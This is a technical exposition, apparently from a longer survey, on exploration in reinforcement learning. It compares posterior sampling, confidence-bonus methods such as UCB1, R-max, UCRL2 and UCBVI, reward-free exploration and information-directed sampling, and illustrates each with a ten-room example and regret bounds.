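Tarbouriech and colleagues also show that fresh randomness does no harm if the learner accounts for how it reached its current state. After one step, the learner can choose the action that is best given that the first step was right. The first step is right only if the end pays +1, so the learner always continues, and it again needs two episodes on average. In the ten rooms, an agent using this rule would step forward from the entrance with probability 2.3% and then continue to the last room.

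When a problem has no episodes, the learner needs another rule for when to redraw. In *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes*, Ouyang, Gagrani and colleagues (2017) have it redraw once the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, or once it has used the current draw for longer than the previous one. The second condition makes the intervals between draws grow only gradually, so the learner has time for longer and longer plans without keeping a bad draw indefinitely.

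### Too little weight on the truth

A belief with s = 0.02 is confidently wrong, and posterior sampling acts on such beliefs. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, measure the harm this does in a simple problem with two actions and two possible worlds. Action B succeeds half the time in both worlds. Action A succeeds slightly more than half the time in the true world and slightly less in the other.

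Let p be the prior weight on the true world. The learner takes A with probability p at first, and it learns nothing from B, since B's results look the same in both worlds. Liu and Li prove that regret after T rounds is at most of the order of √(T/p), as long as no single result can shift the odds between the worlds by more than a fixed factor. This order can't be improved, because for every p up to one half and every T of at least 1/p, they construct a problem in which regret is at least √(T/p)/238. A prior that gives the true world a hundredth as much weight can therefore lead to about ten times as much regret.

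If p is below 1/T, then √(T/p) is larger than T, and the bound guarantees nothing. This agrees with the calculation for the ten rooms. With s = 0.05, the agent assigns a probability of one in 32,000 to the last room being worthwhile, so for the first several thousand episodes it most likely behaves exactly like a greedy agent.

A confident prior also has a benefit, since regret is only of order √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1. The learner can't get this lower regret without the risk, because that would require knowing beforehand whether the prior was good.

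The proof uses the fact that, under Bayesian updating, the average of 1/p_t never changes, where p_t is the weight on the true world after t rounds. This weight therefore has at most a one in ten chance of ever falling to a tenth of its starting value, and at most a one in a hundred chance of ever falling to a hundredth. So bad luck in the data rarely makes a prior much worse than it was. The harm comes mostly from a low starting weight, and from how rarely a learner with a small p_t tries the action that would raise it.

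### Priors that look neutral

A designer who doesn't want to bias the learner might choose a non-informative prior. Honda and Takemura (2013), in *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors*, show that this choice can lead to high regret. In their problem, each action's rewards follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. They consider priors proportional to (σ²)^(−1−α), where σ² is the variance. If α is negative, as with the uniform prior (α = −1), regret grows as slowly in the long run as any reasonable learner can achieve. The reference prior (α = 0) doesn't achieve this, and with the Jeffreys prior (α = 1/2) expected regret grows like a power of T instead of its logarithm.

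Suppose, for example, that the best action has a mean reward of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the alternative has a known reward of 0.9. Under the Jeffreys prior, the learner begins by trying the best action twice and gets, say, 0.39 and 0.41. Because these rewards are so close, it infers that the action's rewards hardly vary, and its posterior for the mean concentrates near 0.40. From then on, it draws a mean above 0.9 only about once in 10,000 rounds.

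In about 1% of runs, two results fall within 0.02 of each other. Halving that distance makes such pairs half as common but the wait four times as long, so closer pairs add more and more to the average wait, which is infinite. With the uniform prior, Honda and Takemura's learner starts with five tries. Halving the spread of five results also quadruples the wait, but it makes such a start about one-sixteenth as common, so the average stays finite.

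Most runs go well under either the Jeffreys or the reference prior. Honda and Takemura point out that expected regret is high because a small share of runs have enormous losses, and they think both priors may still be good choices for someone who only wants to do well with high probability. An operator who runs the learner once in each of a thousand shops will probably see some of the bad runs.

### Approximate beliefs

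Exact posteriors often take too much computation, so practical systems sample from an approximation. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (2019) considers bandit learners whose approximation Q stays within a fixed distance of the true posterior P in every round. The result depends on how we measure that distance.

In the first case, P gives action B a 1% chance of being the best and Q gives it none. Variational inference, a common method, minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q to P, which here is only log(1/0.99), or about 0.01. The approximation is excellent by this measure, yet the learner never tries B. If B is better and the other actions give no information about it, regret grows linearly.

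Now suppose that P puts practically all its probability on A being best, while Q still gives B a 10% chance. The divergence in the other direction, from P to Q, is log(1/0.9), or about 0.11. This learner takes B in a tenth of all rounds however much data it collects, so its regret is linear too.

Forced exploration, which means occasionally trying every action regardless of beliefs, fixes the first learner. It makes the true posterior concentrate on the best action. A distance like the first then limits how far the approximation can err, because the distance becomes very large if Q puts weight where P has almost none. The paper proves that regret grows more slowly than T under this kind of distance, even if the permitted error is large. For distances that allow the second failure, it finds that regret can grow more slowly than T only if errors of that kind occur in a share of rounds that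 shrinks to zero.

Forcing an agent to try an option takes one decision in a bandit, but it would take ten in a row in the ten rooms. Forcing those decisions at random would again mean waiting a thousand episodes or more.

### Many unknown weights

Small errors in individual unknowns can also add up. In linear bandits with d features, posterior sampling has regret of about d√T when averaged over the prior. But Hamidi and Bayati show in *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (2020) that in the worst case its regret can grow linearly for a time exponential in d.

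In a simplified version of the problem, each of the d estimated weights is off by about one standard deviation, so the combined error has a length of about √d standard deviations. If the environment offers an action whose features point exactly along this error, the action looks √d standard deviations worse than it is. But the learner's draws vary by only one standard deviation in any given direction. With 25 features, a draw has to be five standard deviations high to offset the error, which happens once in 3.5 million rounds. With 100 features it has to be ten, as for the narrowest belief about the last room. If the only other option gives a safe reward and no information, the learner will choose the safe option almost every time.

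Such an alignment would be very unlikely in a typical problem, so the average guarantee still holds. It matters more if someone else chooses which actions the learner sees.

### Bolder draws

The most direct fix is to inflate the variance by drawing from a distribution wider than the posterior. In a linear problem, multiplying the standard deviation by about √d is enough for a worst-case regret bound of about d√(dT). With 100 features, this bound is ten times the average-case one. Hamidi and Bayati show that posterior sampling generally needs this inflation, but a slightly modified version needs much less when the best actions are varied enough.

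In the ten rooms, doubling the standard deviation of the draws from 0.05 to 0.1 cuts the wait from 32,000 episodes to 44. Starting from 0.02, doubling it to 0.04 cuts the wait to 3.5 million episodes, and quadrupling it to 0.08 cuts the wait to about 160. But wider draws slow the learner down later, because with draws twice as wide it needs about four times as many tries of two actions to tell them apart as reliably.

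Another approach is to make the draws optimistic. Benedict May and colleagues (2012), in *Optimistic Bayesian Sampling in Contextual-Bandit Problems*, replace any draw below the mean with the mean. This keeps the learner from neglecting an action because of a low draw, but it wouldn't help the ten-room agent, because raising low draws to 0.5 doesn't lift any of them above 0.70.

A learner can also draw several models and combine their most favourable parts. Osband and colleagues describe an earlier method, BOSS, that does this, but they regard the extra construction as unnecessary for good average results. With ten draws per episode and s = 0.1, at least one draw exceeds 0.70 in about 21% of episodes, so the wait falls from 44 episodes to 5. But n draws multiply the chance by at most n. With s = 0.02, the wait would be about 10¹⁷ episodes even with a million draws per episode.

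Tong Zhang's *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes a different fix. After each round, the learner updates its beliefs on the data and also multiplies each model's weight by exp(λv), where λ is a small constant and v is the highest reward the model predicts for any action, up to a cap. A model that predicts more reward than the learner is getting therefore gains weight until the learner tests it.

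Each time the agent with s = 0.02 leaves at once, it gets no new evidence about the last room, but the bonus increases the relative weight of models in which that room's reward exceeds 0.70. With λ = 0.1, the agent first walks after about 10,000 episodes. That is slow, but without the bonus the wait was about 10²³ episodes. A smaller λ lengthens the wait proportionally, while a larger one keeps favouring over-optimistic models even after the agent has gathered evidence. Zhang proves worst-case regret bounds for this method and shows that ordinary posterior sampling explores too little in some problems where its beliefs are too pessimistic.

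Posterior sampling can also have worst-case guarantees without drawing a full model. In *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (2025), Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati keep a normal distribution for the total future reward of each state-action pair and draw from that. Their regret bound is about H²√(SAT) for episodes of H decisions, which is a factor of H above the lower bound for any method.

### Finding the best policy instead of earning reward

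An operator may care more about ending up with the right policy than about reward during learning. Posterior sampling isn't well suited to that goal, because it tests alternatives less often as it becomes more confident. A learner that is 99.9% sure that A beats B tries B about once in a thousand rounds, so it takes a very long time to become much surer.

*Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) combines posterior draws with an online learning algorithm that guides exploration, instead of relying on the draws alone. The goal is to find a policy within ε of the best, with at most a δ chance of error. As δ shrinks, the number of episodes the method needs approaches the theoretical minimum, and each episode takes no more computation than in standard model-based methods.

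### Passive or exploring?

In May 2026, Parikh and colleagues classified posterior sampling as passive learning. They defined a passive policy as one that depends only on the current state and current beliefs, and argued that posterior sampling never deliberately departs from those beliefs. By October they had reclassified it, along with UCB, as an exploring strategy, one that may take actions the greedy policy doesn't recommend.

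The May label has some merit. The ten-room agent walks to the last room because its posterior sample makes the trip look worthwhile, and it never calculates what it might learn there. If passive learning means never choosing an action for the information it gives, posterior sampling is passive in how it selects actions.

But the May version draws a much stronger conclusion from this. It considers a chain of length k in which the simulator is wrong about what happens near the end. Let p be the prior probability that continuing is the right choice at that point. The paper argues that posterior sampling reaches that point within T steps with probability at most T × p^(k−1). For p = 1/2, k = 31 and T = 1,000, this bound is about one in a million.

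The proof assumes that the learner draws a new model at every decision, and it treats the k − 1 decisions as independent. Strens's algorithm draws one model per episode. If the learner already knows how to move along the chain, every step depends on whether the sampled model makes the end worth reaching. A single favourable draw then makes all the steps right, so the chance of reaching the end in an episode is p rather than p^(k−1). With p = 1/2, the learner needs two episodes on average, as in the chain that Tarbouriech and colleagues analyse.

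The power of k − 1 can be far too pessimistic even when each step has its own unknown. Suppose a lock has ten two-way choices and the learner knows the reward is worth having. It starts with no idea which option is right at any point, so its first draw has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being entirely correct. But a wrong choice leads to a dead end and reveals the right option at that point, so the learner never repeats the mistake. On average, it guesses wrong five times and opens the lock in the sixth episode.

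The October label therefore fits better. The reachability gap depends on which pairs the learner visits, regardless of why, and with s = 0.1 the agent reaches a room that no greedy agent would enter. By the strict definition of the two gaps, the same holds for s = 0.02, since any nonzero chance of reaching the room makes the loss local. But in practice, an agent with so narrow a belief is as stuck as a greedy one. Posterior sampling can fairly be called exploring only when its draws vary enough to reach the threshold in the time available.

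Parikh and colleagues' October version takes some of this decision away from the prior. It draws around the current estimate with a standard deviation of

s₀ × n₀/(n₀ + N),

where N is the number of visits to the pair and n₀ is the number of observations that the simulator's figure counts for. At an unvisited pair the width is s₀, however much the operator trusts the simulator, so a large n₀ can't switch exploration off. The width then shrinks faster than a true posterior's would. With n₀ = 25, it falls to a quarter of s₀ after 75 visits, while a normal posterior that started with the same width would still have half.

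This version also draws a new table every day, and each vending machine places one order a day, so there is a new draw for every decision. Redrawing daily doesn't interrupt the trial of a larger order, which takes only one decision. If a change brought a benefit only after ten unusual orders in a row, the operator would do better to keep each draw for at least ten days.

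## When do confidence bonuses and other directed methods reach unvisited states?

A posterior-sampling agent enters the last of the ten rooms only after it happens to draw a high reward for that room. An optimistic agent instead adds a bonus to its estimate for every state-action pair it knows little about, then follows whichever plan looks best. If the raised estimate is right, the agent has found something good. If it's too high, the visit produces data on that pair, the bonus shrinks, and the agent switches to another plan.

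### UCB1

The best-known rule of this kind is UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analyse for bandit problems with rewards between 0 and 1. The learner tries every action once. After that, it picks the action with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the learner has tried that action. The bonus shrinks as n grows. For a neglected action, n stays the same while ln t keeps rising, so the bonus slowly grows until the learner tries the action again.

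In the earlier example, actions A and B have success rates of 0.6 and 0.4. If A fails once and B succeeds once, a greedy learner that compares plain averages never returns to A. A UCB1 learner tries A again by the seventh round, even if B has succeeded every time.

UCB1 can pick a worse action for only two reasons. One is that an average is off by more than its bonus. The ln t term makes the bonus large enough that such errors lead to only a constant number of extra trials, however long the learner runs. The other is that the worse action's bonus is still more than half of Δ, the difference between the two true averages. Over T rounds, this can't happen after about (8 ln T)/Δ² trials of the worse action. Each trial loses Δ, so each worse action adds at most

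(8 ln T)/Δ + 4.3Δ

to expected regret. In the two-action problem, that comes to about 370 over 10,000 rounds and 550 over a million. The greedy learner's expected regret is at least 500 over 10,000 rounds and 50,000 over a million.

Random choice can also do well in bandits. Auer and colleagues ran several learners for 100,000 rounds on seven problems. An epsilon-greedy learner whose ε fell in proportion to 1/t almost always did best when tuned to the problem, but its results worsened quickly when the tuning was off. A refined version of UCB1 came close in most cases without such tuning, although they could not prove a regret bound for it. The main benefit of a confidence bonus in a bandit problem is therefore that it needs less tuning. Its advantage over random choice is much larger when the neglected state-action pair is many steps away.

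### Two conditions for a bonus to work

When reaching a neglected state-action pair requires a detour of several steps, the bonus must be large enough to outweigh the mistaken estimate, and the agent's planning must carry the bonus back from that pair to the decisions that lead there.

Suppose the ten-room agent adds a bonus b to its estimate for the last room and none to the facts it is sure of. At the entrance, the full walk appears to earn 0.40 + b and leaving earns 0.60, so the agent walks only if b is more than 0.20.

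| Bonus on the last room | What the walk appears to earn at the entrance | First walk |
|---|---|---|
| Capped at 0.15 | At most 0.55 | Never |
| 0.05 × √(2 ln t) in episode t | Passes 0.60 when ln t reaches 8 | After about 3,000 episodes |
| 0.25, used only to choose actions at the last room | 0.40 | Never |
| 0.25, included in planning | 0.65 | First episode |

The capped bonus is too small, and waiting doesn't help because the bonus can't grow. In the third row, the bonus is large enough that it would change the agent's choice at the last room, but the agent decides at the entrance, where its estimate for going on doesn't include the bonus.

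Applying UCB1 separately at each position wouldn't fix this. The agent would occasionally step forward because it had rarely done so, but it would reach each room on only a fraction of its visits to the previous one, much as it would if it chose at random.

The growing bonus in the second row corresponds to a belief with a standard deviation of 0.05, so we can compare optimism with posterior sampling for equally wide beliefs:

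| Standard deviation | Optimistic agent's first walk | Posterior sampling's average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Episode 8 | 44 episodes |
| 0.05 | About episode 3,000 | 32,000 episodes |
| 0.02 | About episode 5 × 10²¹ | About 10²³ episodes |

The optimistic agent is faster in every row, but it still gets stuck if it is confidently wrong. UCB1's own bonus avoids this because it doesn't use the agent's confidence. It assumes only that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Even if the mistaken belief counted as 25 observations, the bonus √(2 ln t / 25) would exceed 0.20 from the second episode onwards.

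An agent can check a room that turns out to be poor without losing much reward. If the last room really had a reward of 0.5, the agent with a standard deviation of 0.05 would lose 0.20 on its first walk. If its original belief counts as one observation, the bonus would then be 0.05 × √(2 ln t / 2), and the agent wouldn't check again for about nine million episodes.

### Known and unknown states

The first algorithm with a proof that it explores a general multi-step problem efficiently was E³, short for "Explicit Explore or Exploit". In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) describe how it sorts states into known and unknown ones:

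1. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there.
2. Once it has tried every action in a state often enough to estimate the results accurately, the state becomes known.
3. In a known state, the agent plans with a model of the known states only. The model replaces everything outside them with a single state called "unknown".
4. The agent first works out the most reward it can earn without leaving the known states. If that is close to the best possible, it follows that plan. If not, it follows the plan most likely to reach "unknown".

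The algorithm works because one of the two plans must always be good. The best policy in the real world earns part of its expected reward from runs that stay among known states and the rest from runs that leave them. If staying among known states earns α less than the best possible reward, the runs that leave must supply at least α. No run earns more than some maximum G, so those runs have a total probability of at least α/G. Some plan therefore reaches an unknown state with at least that probability, and the agent can find it.

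If only the last room is unknown, a policy that stays in the known part of the building can earn at most 0.60, while the best policy earns 0.90. The shortfall is 0.30 and no run earns more than 1, so some plan must reach the last room with a probability of at least 0.30. The full walk reaches it every time. The simplest version of E³ needs the best achievable reward as an input to detect the shortfall, but Kearns and Singh later remove this requirement.

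*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) merges the two plans into one. The agent assumes that every unknown pair gives the highest possible reward and leads to an imaginary state where that reward continues forever. It then follows the best plan under this assumption. If the plan stays among known pairs, it is close to optimal, because no plan that visits unknown pairs looked better even with the highest reward assumed there. Otherwise, the agent soon reaches an unknown pair and learns about it. The method also works in games against an opponent, where the agent can't choose freely between exploring and exploiting because the opponent influences which states come next.

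Both algorithms meet the two conditions for a bonus, because they ignore what the agent previously believed about unknown pairs and plan many steps ahead. Suppose an R-max agent in the ten-room building is told only the penalty for each step and that no reward exceeds 1.0, and it treats a pair as known after one visit. In the first episode, it leaves at the entrance, predicting a reward of 1.0, and gets 0.6. In later episodes, it tries leaving from the first room, then the second, and so on. It enters the last room in the eleventh episode, having lost 3.45 in total compared with the best policy. The greedy agent's loss passes that figure in the twelfth episode and keeps growing. With thirty rooms, the R-max agent needs 31 episodes to reach the last room, while uniform random choice needs about a billion.

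The R-max agent depends on a correct upper limit for rewards. If the designer set the limit at 0.65, and leaving was already known to be worth 0.60, the walk would appear to earn at most 0.55, so the agent would never take it.

Kearns and Singh, like Brafman and Tennenholtz, prove that the number of steps before the agent earns close to the best possible reward is polynomial in the number of states, the planning length, the required accuracy and the permitted chance of failure. They assume that the agent always recognises which state it is in, and that it can keep returning to the states it needs to learn about. The polynomials are enormous. One term in the R-max threshold for calling a pair known is

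(4NTR/ε)³ visits,

where N is the number of states, T the planning length, R the highest reward and ε the permitted error. With N = T = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 64 billion visits to each pair.

Thorough exploration can also earn less than greedy behaviour over a short run. *A Bayesian Sampling Approach to Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth, Li and colleagues, 2009) compared learners on a five-state chain. One action moves forward and earns 10 at the far end; the other returns to the start and earns 2. In a fifth of cases, the two outcomes are switched. The table gives average total rewards over 1,000 steps, compared with 3,677 for the best policy. BOSS combines the most favourable parts of several posterior draws.

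| Learner | Knows that all pairs share one slip rate | Knows that each action has one slip rate | Learns every pair separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior-mean (greedy) | 3,642 | 3,257 | 3,078 |
| Variant of R-max | 3,404 | 3,383 | 2,810 |
| BOSS | 3,657 | 3,651 | 3,003 |

The greedy learner beats the R-max variant in two of the three columns. In this chain, random slips sometimes move a learner forward whatever action it chooses, so even a greedy one gets some data about the far end. The greedy learner does badly compared with BOSS only in the middle column.

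### Confidence bounds for whole models

R-max treats a state-action pair as completely unknown until it reaches the visit threshold, and as completely known afterwards. UCRL2, from *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010), makes this transition gradual. For each pair, the agent keeps a range of rewards and transition probabilities that fit the data, and these ranges narrow as it visits the pair more often. It then follows the best policy for the most favourable model within those ranges.

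For S states and A actions, its regret after T steps is at most on the order of DS√(AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. D is the diameter, the average number of steps needed to travel between the hardest pair of states to connect, and it is infinite if some state has no way out. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below about √(DSAT) in every problem. The two bounds differ by a factor of √(DS).

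*Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) introduced UCBVI, a simpler method for problems with episodes. It plans backwards from the end of the episode. At each step, the value of an action is its estimated reward, plus the average value of the next state, plus a bonus that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of visits. The value of the next state includes its own bonuses, so a bonus on the last room reaches the entrance after ten rounds of planning.

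In a problem with S states, A actions and H decisions per episode, the best version of UCBVI has a regret bound of about √(HSAT) over a large number T of decisions. This matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors and holds with high probability in every problem of that size. The earlier bound for posterior sampling was larger by a factor of √(HS) and held only on average over the prior.

Such a guarantee requires large bonuses. In the simpler version of UCBVI, the bonus is about H/√n, ignoring a constant and a logarithm. With ten decisions per episode, it stays above the critical 0.20 until the agent has visited a pair 2,500 times. A designer who knows that no episode's total reward can exceed 1 could use about 1/√n, which falls to 0.20 after 25 visits. During those visits, the agent may choose clearly poor actions, and Parikh and colleagues warn that an operator who explores on every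 unit has no limit on losses and can go bankrupt.

### Exploring without a reward

An optimistic agent stops investigating a state-action pair once that pair can't improve its total reward. If the designer later changes the reward, the old data may not cover what now matters. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin et al., 2020) therefore separates exploration from planning. The agent first explores without seeing any rewards, then receives a reward function and has to find a good policy for it using only the data it has already collected.

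The agent can't learn about every state, because some are nearly impossible to reach. Jin and colleagues call a state δ-significant at step h if at least one policy reaches it at that step with a probability of at least δ. To find a policy within about ε of the best, they set

δ = ε/(2SH²).

Insignificant states are safe to ignore because mistakes there lose little reward in total. There are at most SH state-step pairs. A policy reaches each insignificant pair with probability below ε/(2SH²), and a mistake there loses at most H if each reward is at most 1. The total loss is therefore at most SH × ε/(2SH²) × H = ε/2.

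The exploration has two stages:

1. For each state and step, the agent pretends that being in that state at that step gives a reward of 1 and that everything else gives 0. The best policy for this pretend reward is the one most likely to get there. The agent runs an existing optimistic algorithm to learn good policies for the target, and changes them to pick a random action on arrival.
2. The agent pools the policies it has learned for all the targets. In each later episode, it picks one at random, follows it and records the results.

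The pooled data then contain each pair of a significant state and an action at least 1/(2SAH) times as often as any policy could have visited it. In the ten-room building, some policy enters the last room in every episode, so the pool enters it at least once in 2 × 10 × 2 × 10 = 400 episodes. With thirty rooms, the pool enters the last room at least once in 3,600 episodes, compared with about once in a billion for uniform choice. This doesn't contradict the exponential lower bound of Xiao and colleagues, because that bound is for a data-collecting policy chosen before the learner has seen anything.

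The number of exploration episodes is at most of the order of

H⁵S²A/ε² + S⁴AH⁷/ε,

ignoring logarithmic factors. Jin and colleagues prove that at least about H²S²A/ε² are necessary. That is S times as many as for a single known reward, so preparing for any reward costs much more when there are many states. The upper bound is useful mainly for how it scales. With ten states, two actions, ten decisions and ε = 0.1, the first term is 2 billion and the supposedly minor second term is a thousand times larger.

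Later methods need fewer episodes. According to *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Kaufmann and colleagues replaced the state-by-state search with confidence bounds that hold for every reward function at once. Ménard and colleagues then reduced the number of episodes by another factor of H by using a bonus that falls like 1/n instead of 1/√n. After 100 visits, the 1/n bonus has fallen to a hundredth of its starting value, and the 1/√n bonus only to a tenth. R-max can also explore without rewards if the designer sets the reward of every known state to zero, but Jin and colleagues find that it needs far more data.

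### Which states can the learner reach at all?

An agent that has never visited a state may not have tried hard enough, or the state may be out of reach. *Active Coverage for PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a way to estimate which. The agent again rewards itself only for arriving at the state in question, and counts its arrivals n over T episodes. If T is large enough, the highest probability with which any policy reaches the state lies, with high probability, between

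n/(2T) − e/16 and 2n/T + e/4,

where e is the chosen precision. Suppose that e is 0.01 and 10,000 episodes are enough. If the agent arrives 1,000 times, the true figure is between about 5% and 20%. If it never arrives, the figure is between 0 and 0.25%, so the agent can conclude that the state hardly matters, though not that it is unreachable.

The same idea makes forced exploration practical when a detour takes many steps. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* forces the agent toward a destination rather than forcing a single action. The agent picks a state, an action and a step at random, treats that combination as the only source of reward, and uses UCBVI to plan a route there. The ten-room building has 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 combinations, so an agent that has learned the layout enters the last room at least once per 200 forced episodes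 on average.

A company may run many copies of a system at once but be able to update them only occasionally. Barnea, Levy and Mansour (2026), in *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration*, study how many updates such a group needs. In each phase, every agent runs one episode with a fixed policy, and the agents pool their results only afterwards. If there are as many phases as decisions per episode, a polynomial number of agents is enough. The group learns about the first decision in the first phase, uses this to send agents to every reachable state at the second decision, and continues this way for later decisions.

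With fewer phases, the agents have to guess several decisions in a row, so running more copies of a system is a poor substitute for updating it more often. Barnea and colleagues prove that with p phases, the group needs at least on the order of A^(H/p)/p agents. For thirty two-way decisions, that is about a billion agents with one phase and about 340 with three.

A state whose highest probability of being reached is close to the threshold may, by chance, count as reachable in one run and negligible in the next, so two runs of the same method may produce different policies. Hopkins, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Generative to Episodic*, design a learner that, with high probability, returns exactly the same policy when rerun with fresh data and the same internal random numbers. It estimates how often an ordinary exploration run would select each state, then rounds these frequencies to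 a fixed set that two runs will probably share. For short episodes with S states and A actions, the amount of data it needs grows like S²A, compared with S⁷A⁷ for the best earlier method.

### Informative actions that are never best

An optimistic learner tries an action only if that action might be the best one. Lattimore and Szepesvári criticise this in *The End of Optimism?* (2017), because trying a clearly inferior action can provide information about the others with the least loss of reward.

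Here is a simple case of the argument. Action A earns u on average, B earns v, and C earns 0.99u + 0.02v. The true values are u = 1 and v = 0, so A earns 1, B earns 0 and C earns 0.99. The learner knows the formulas but not u or v, and the noise in its rewards has a standard deviation of 1. C is better than A only if v is more than half of u.

Trying B would settle this quickly. But an optimistic learner stops trying B once it is confident that v is below 1, since B then can't be the best action. Its data still allow v to be 0.9, which would make C better than A, so it keeps trying C, whose reward hardly depends on v. By a rough calculation for a million rounds, it tries C about 200,000 times and loses about 2,100 in total. A learner that tried B about 110 times would rule out C and lose only about 110.

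Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that neither optimism nor posterior sampling achieves the best possible long-run regret in linear bandits in general, and that both can be arbitrarily far from it. The optimistic learner in the example does eventually settle on A, so the criticism is about efficiency.

Information-directed sampling, proposed by Russo and Van Roy in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014), directly accounts for the value of information. For each action, the learner works out how much reward it expects to lose and how much the result would reduce its uncertainty about which action is best. It then chooses actions to minimise the squared expected loss divided by the information gained.

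Suppose the ten-room agent believes that the last room's reward is 1.0 with probability 10% and 0.5 otherwise. A notice at the entrance now gives the true reward, but an agent that stops to read it only has time to leave afterwards, for a total reward of 0.55.

| Choice | Expected loss | Information gained | Loss² / information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 0.03 | 0 | Infinite |
| Read the notice, then leave | 0.08 | 0.325 | 0.020 |
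| Walk to the last room | 0.18 | 0.325 | 0.100 |

Neither an optimistic agent nor a posterior-sampling one would ever read the notice, because reading it is never the best plan, whatever the room holds. Information-directed sampling can also choose between plans at random, and the best mix here is to read the notice 60% of the time and otherwise leave at once. After reading the notice, the agent knows which plan is best.

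Kirschner and colleagues later proved, in *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling* (2021), that a version of this method achieves the best long-run regret in linear bandits. But an agent using it wouldn't read the notice if its prior ruled out a reward above 0.70, because it would expect to learn nothing useful. Computing how much information each possible plan would provide can also be very hard in problems with many steps.

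### Bonuses when states never repeat

Counting visits is useless if no state occurs twice. A robot's camera almost never records exactly the same image twice, so almost every image would get the full bonus. The agent needs to measure how similar a new state is to earlier ones.

If rewards and transitions depend linearly on a list of features φ, a standard bonus is proportional to √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over all past visits. Suppose there are two features and the agent has seen the combination (1, 0) 99 times. Λ then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, so the bonus factor is 0.1 for (1, 0) and 1 for (0, 1). A state the agent has never visited still gets a small bonus if it is made up of familiar features. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) uses such a bonus, divided by H, as the only reward during exploration,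 so the agent seeks out the feature combinations its data cover worst.

Neural networks offer no such formula, and practical systems use substitutes. Bellemare and colleagues, in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), train a model that assigns a probability to each image. If p is the probability of an image before the model trains on it once more and q is the probability afterwards, they define a pseudo-count of

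p(1 − q)/(q − p).

If the probability rises from 1% to 1.98%, the pseudo-count is about 1, as if the agent had seen the image once before. If it rises only to 1.001%, the pseudo-count is about 990.

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda and colleagues train one network to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights, and use the prediction error as the bonus. The error is small for images like those the agent has seen and larger for new ones. With this bonus, their agent scored above the human average on Montezuma's Revenge, which had been so hard for epsilon-greedy agents. But these bonuses depend on how a network generalises. If it generalises from visited rooms to an unexplored one, the bonus there can be too small to outweigh a low estimate, and the agent stays away, as it does with the bonus capped at 0.15.

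For general function approximation, early regret bounds grew with the size of the whole set of possible models. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) explain in *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* that a later optimistic method achieved bounds that depend only on the set of possible value functions, which can be far smaller. But researchers knew that method to work only when the environment follows fixed probabilities, not when an adversary can change it.

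Directed exploration may also fail when the agent can't recognise states. The learner in the previous section opened its ten-choice lock quickly because it could recognise each dead end. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) describes a lock in which the learner sees complex observations instead of the underlying states. A learner that always starts at the beginning then has to guess the whole key at once, which takes a number of episodes exponential in the key's length.

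## When do regret guarantees stop protecting the learner?

The greedy ten-room agent loses 0.30 in every episode, so its average regret stays at 0.30. The regret bounds for posterior sampling, UCRL2 and UCBVI all grow more slowly than time, so where they hold, average regret must shrink towards zero and a gap like the greedy agent's cannot stay open. In May 2026, Parikh and colleagues argued that posterior sampling and UCB can both leave a reachability gap open at any horizon, but their claim is about different algorithms from the ones those bounds cover.

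### The combination lock

The May theorem applies to the chain from the section on posterior sampling, a chain that works like a combination lock. The learner's chance of reaching the last of k states within T steps is at most T × p^(k−1), where p is the chance that each choice is right.

"At any horizon" could mean two things here. If we fix the number of steps first, we can always choose a chain so long that the learner almost certainly won't reach the end. This is consistent with the regret theorems, because their bounds grow with the number of states. For 31 states and 1,000 decisions, the bound of Osband and colleagues is about 143,000 if we take its constant factor as 1, although no learner can lose more than 1,000. If we fix the chain first and let the learner run, T × p^(k−1) eventually exceeds 1 and no longer limits anything, so the theorem doesn't show that the gap in any particular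 chain lasts forever.

The two results would contradict each other on how long the learner needs if they applied to the same algorithm, but the May proof assumes a new draw at every decision and Osband and colleagues assume one per episode. One example is a chain of 61 states where leaving gives a reward of 0.5 and reaching the end gives 1 or 0 with equal prior odds. After 10¹⁵ decisions, posterior sampling has at most a 1 in 1,150 chance of having seen the end, according to the May bound. A learner that hasn't seen it loses 0.25 per episode on average, or about 4 trillion in total, whereas the bound of Osband and colleagues limits the total loss to about 1 trillion.

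In an appendix, Parikh and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that the result extends to a whole class of policies. The table compares the four kinds of policy they listed with the standard results.

| Policy in the May conjecture | Does the gap stay open in a long chain? |
|---|---|
| Posterior-mean | Yes, if its beliefs favour leaving |
| Softmax with a bounded temperature | In practice yes, since the wait grows exponentially with the length of the chain |
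| UCB with a bonus that shrinks as a power of the number of visits | Only if the starting bonus is too small or planning ignores it |
| Posterior sampling | Yes if it redraws at every step; with one draw per episode, only if its beliefs give the truth too little weight |

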